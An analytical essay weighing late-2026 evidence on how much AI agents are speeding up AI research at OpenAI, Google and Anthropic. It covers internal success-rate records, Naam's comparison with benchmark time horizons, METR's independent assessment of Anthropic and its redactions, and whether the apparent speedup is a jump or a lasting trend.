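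Forecasts of transformative AI depend on how much AI research is hard to check. Greenblatt thinks AI that excelled only at easily checked software tasks would speed up research moderately, until companies ran short of something else, such as good ideas or computing power for experiments. But he believes a lot of current progress comes from fairly unoriginal research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre judgement would speed it up considerably. If he is right, AI's weak judgement could delay full automation of AI research for years, even while AI made human researchers much faster.

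## Records from inside AI companies

Company records cover whatever the staff needed done, including vague requests and jobs that turn out to be harder than expected, while benchmarks are limited to tasks that can be scored. The records also cover models the public hasn't seen. Their main weakness is that each company decides what to release, and it may want to look advanced to investors and cautious to regulators.

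### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how the company tracks the coding agents its research staff use. An AI classifier reviews tasks researchers gave to agents, estimates how long each would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The task lengths are therefore AI estimates rather than measured human times, and the results probably exclude the tasks that are hardest to judge.

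OpenAI changed the method for a second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). The first two rows of this table come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two come from fitting a curve like METR's to those success rates, using the midpoint of each band of task lengths on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
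|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures are less reliable because they depend on extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the two bands.

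Success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users.

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The success rates understate progress if researchers assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

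Counting only unaided successes would exclude more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data, because they needed at least one human intervention. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks lasting up to a few days under human direction. This is compatible with the data because an intern can receive help, but whether the system meets the goal depends a good deal on how much direction OpenAI allows.

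### Naam's 33-fold gap

Naam compared OpenAI's records, and similar ones from Google, with what benchmarks would predict. Google's figures are in its documentation for the Gemini 4 Argon model, which the company updated on 13 October 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

The comparison requires converting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. Models that have both a score and a measured horizon show how the two rise together, and that relationship can be used to estimate horizons for other models. At Epoch AI's rough rate of 5 points per doubling of the horizon, a model 10 points ahead of another would have a horizon about four times as long.

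Naam finds that, at 80% success, the horizons predicted from the scores of the companies' own models are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario are 111 and 114 times the internal figures. For the best AI as of 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI horizon is close to the 16 minutes implied by the company's success rates.

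Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than either projection. The March and October success rates support this at 80% reliability. At 50% they seem to be much weaker evidence of a growing gap, since they imply a doubling time of five months, which isn't very far from METR's latest figure of 3.6 months.

Some of the gap probably comes from measuring task length differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's classifier may estimate how long a task would take someone who already knows the code. METR found a 5- to 18-fold difference between the two on its own code. That difference alone could shrink a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold, but it wouldn't explain a gap that keeps growing.

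One of the three objections Naam lists to his own argument, that the index might be the wrong measure, has some force. Benjamin Todd, using METR's trend, put the 80% horizon at about three hours in September. Naam's converted figure for the start of that month is nearly nine times longer. Using Todd's figure would reduce the gap with OpenAI's internal horizon from 133-fold to about 15-fold. That is still large, but much of the 133-fold gap seems to come from the conversion.

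Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. This could help explain the 133-fold figure, which compares the best AI available with OpenAI's internal results. It does little to explain the 33-fold and 41-fold figures, which use the index scores of each company's own models. But if Anthropic's agents are much more reliable on real work, OpenAI's records are a poor guide to the most advanced company, and Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

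The last objection is that some tasks may be impossible. A researcher can ask an agent to make a wrong idea work, which no person could do either. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, agents' October success rates on the rest would be 54% and 41%, and the implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 34. Impossible tasks could account for a factor of two, but the 15% is only an illustration, and explaining the whole gap would take a much larger share.

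Naam's argument is strongest as a warning against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can safely hand over to AI. His claim that AI is improving much more slowly on real work matters more for forecasts, but it relies on a few months of data and on the 80% figure, which is the most sensitive to impossible tasks and to the shape of the curve.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

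METR worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held around fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. It took no payment and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

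The AI Futures Project relied on an estimate that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team held this view, and METR considered anything from a 1.3-fold to a threefold speedup possible.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted about equally well. The size of the speedup therefore depends partly on how the scale is spaced, which is Gregory Lewis's objection to the index.

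When METR included models from every developer, the speedup fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. For October 2026, it guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, but it thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure for AI's share.

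### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps:

1. Progress comes from both training computation and better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and computation grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.
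2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speedup, or roughly four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is tenfold.

Cotra noted that this was surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, which was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial had thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

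Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if each line was as useful and concise as before, this implied researchers were more than twice as productive. That assumption is doubtful because AI-written code may well be wordier.

These estimates all put the effect on researchers above twofold, but they range from about 2 to 12, which shows how little anyone outside Anthropic knows about it. Cotra's tenfold figure also depends on METR being right about both the speedup and its cause.

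### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speedup to AI.

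Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. That is plausible, since a rival would want to copy a method that speeds up research. But readers still have to trust METR on the question that matters most for forecasts.

METR's other findings suggest that a company's wording can hide a lot. In August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly but by less than twofold. In a confidential version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under twofold and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that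 the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

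### A steeper slope or a jump?

A line fitted through a sudden jump looks steeper, even if progress is equally fast before and after the jump. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, but one unusually large model adds another 7. Scores rise by 22 points that year, and progress appears to have sped up by about half.

Anthropic's Mythos models could have caused such a jump because they belong to a new and larger family. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a jump with no lasting change in speed. But scores for newer, unreleased models kept rising quickly. Including those scores raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9, and METR thought they made a lasting change more likely than a single jump.

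In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. dprkay tentatively concluded that progress had sped up about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently. The error bars are wide enough that this apparent pattern could be noise.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, questioned what caused the speedup in Anthropic's scores. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If so, AI assistance need not have contributed much to the speedup.

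This explanation fits the smaller 1.4-fold speedup across all developers. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its scores began rising faster. That is only weak evidence against the explanation, because Anthropic may have increased the scale of training later. METR saw evidence that could bear on this, but the public can't assess it.

The cause of the speedup matters more than the exact slope. If it is a late benefit from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's progress would follow a faster trend that might later flatten. If it comes mostly from AI's help with research, better models should speed up research further. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation of this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year, but an unexplained twofold speedup isn't enough to support that calculation.

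### Can agents be unreliable and still double progress?

METR's finding is about how fast benchmark scores are rising at Anthropic, while Naam's is mostly about how reliably agents at OpenAI and Google do messy work on their own. Both can be correct, because an agent can save its user time even if it succeeds less than four times out of five.

OpenAI's October success rate for agents on jobs that would take a researcher three hours was 46%. In this example, handing over such a job and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the researcher has to do the job from scratch when the agent fails, it takes an average of 1 hour 52 minutes, so the researcher is 1.6 times as fast. If an hour's work can rescue a failed attempt, the average falls to 47 minutes and the researcher is 3.8 times as fast. Researchers can gain more by running several agents at once, but they lose much of the benefit if failures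 are hard to spot.

OpenAI's staff seem to value agents highly. The median researcher's daily agent use would have cost $2,400 at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, although a move to more expensive models may explain part of the rise. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents.

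The two findings have different implications for forecasts of when AI will do research without people. With nobody to correct its failures, an 80% horizon of minutes is a serious obstacle. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training Anthropic's models, though staff saw "signs of life". At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. So far the records describe AI that makes researchers much faster, but they contain far less evidence about how soon it could replace them.

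The most useful new evidence would be Anthropic's success rates on its own research tasks, broken down by task length and reported with the number of human interventions. If its agents' 80% horizons are also measured in minutes, rapid gains on its index are a poor sign that full automation is approaching. If their horizons are many hours, the two companies in Naam's figures have fallen behind.

Companies could also run every new model on a fixed sample of old internal tasks, so that changes in what researchers delegate would not affect the results. They could have people attempt some of those tasks to check the classifier's time estimates and identify impossible tasks.

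More models will help distinguish a jump from a lasting change, but perhaps slowly. AECI scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year. After a pure jump, the rate would return to about 15, which should become obvious within months. dprkay's slope of 1.63 times the old rate would give about 25 points a year. After a year, that would differ from METR's line by only four points, or less than one doubling of the time horizon.
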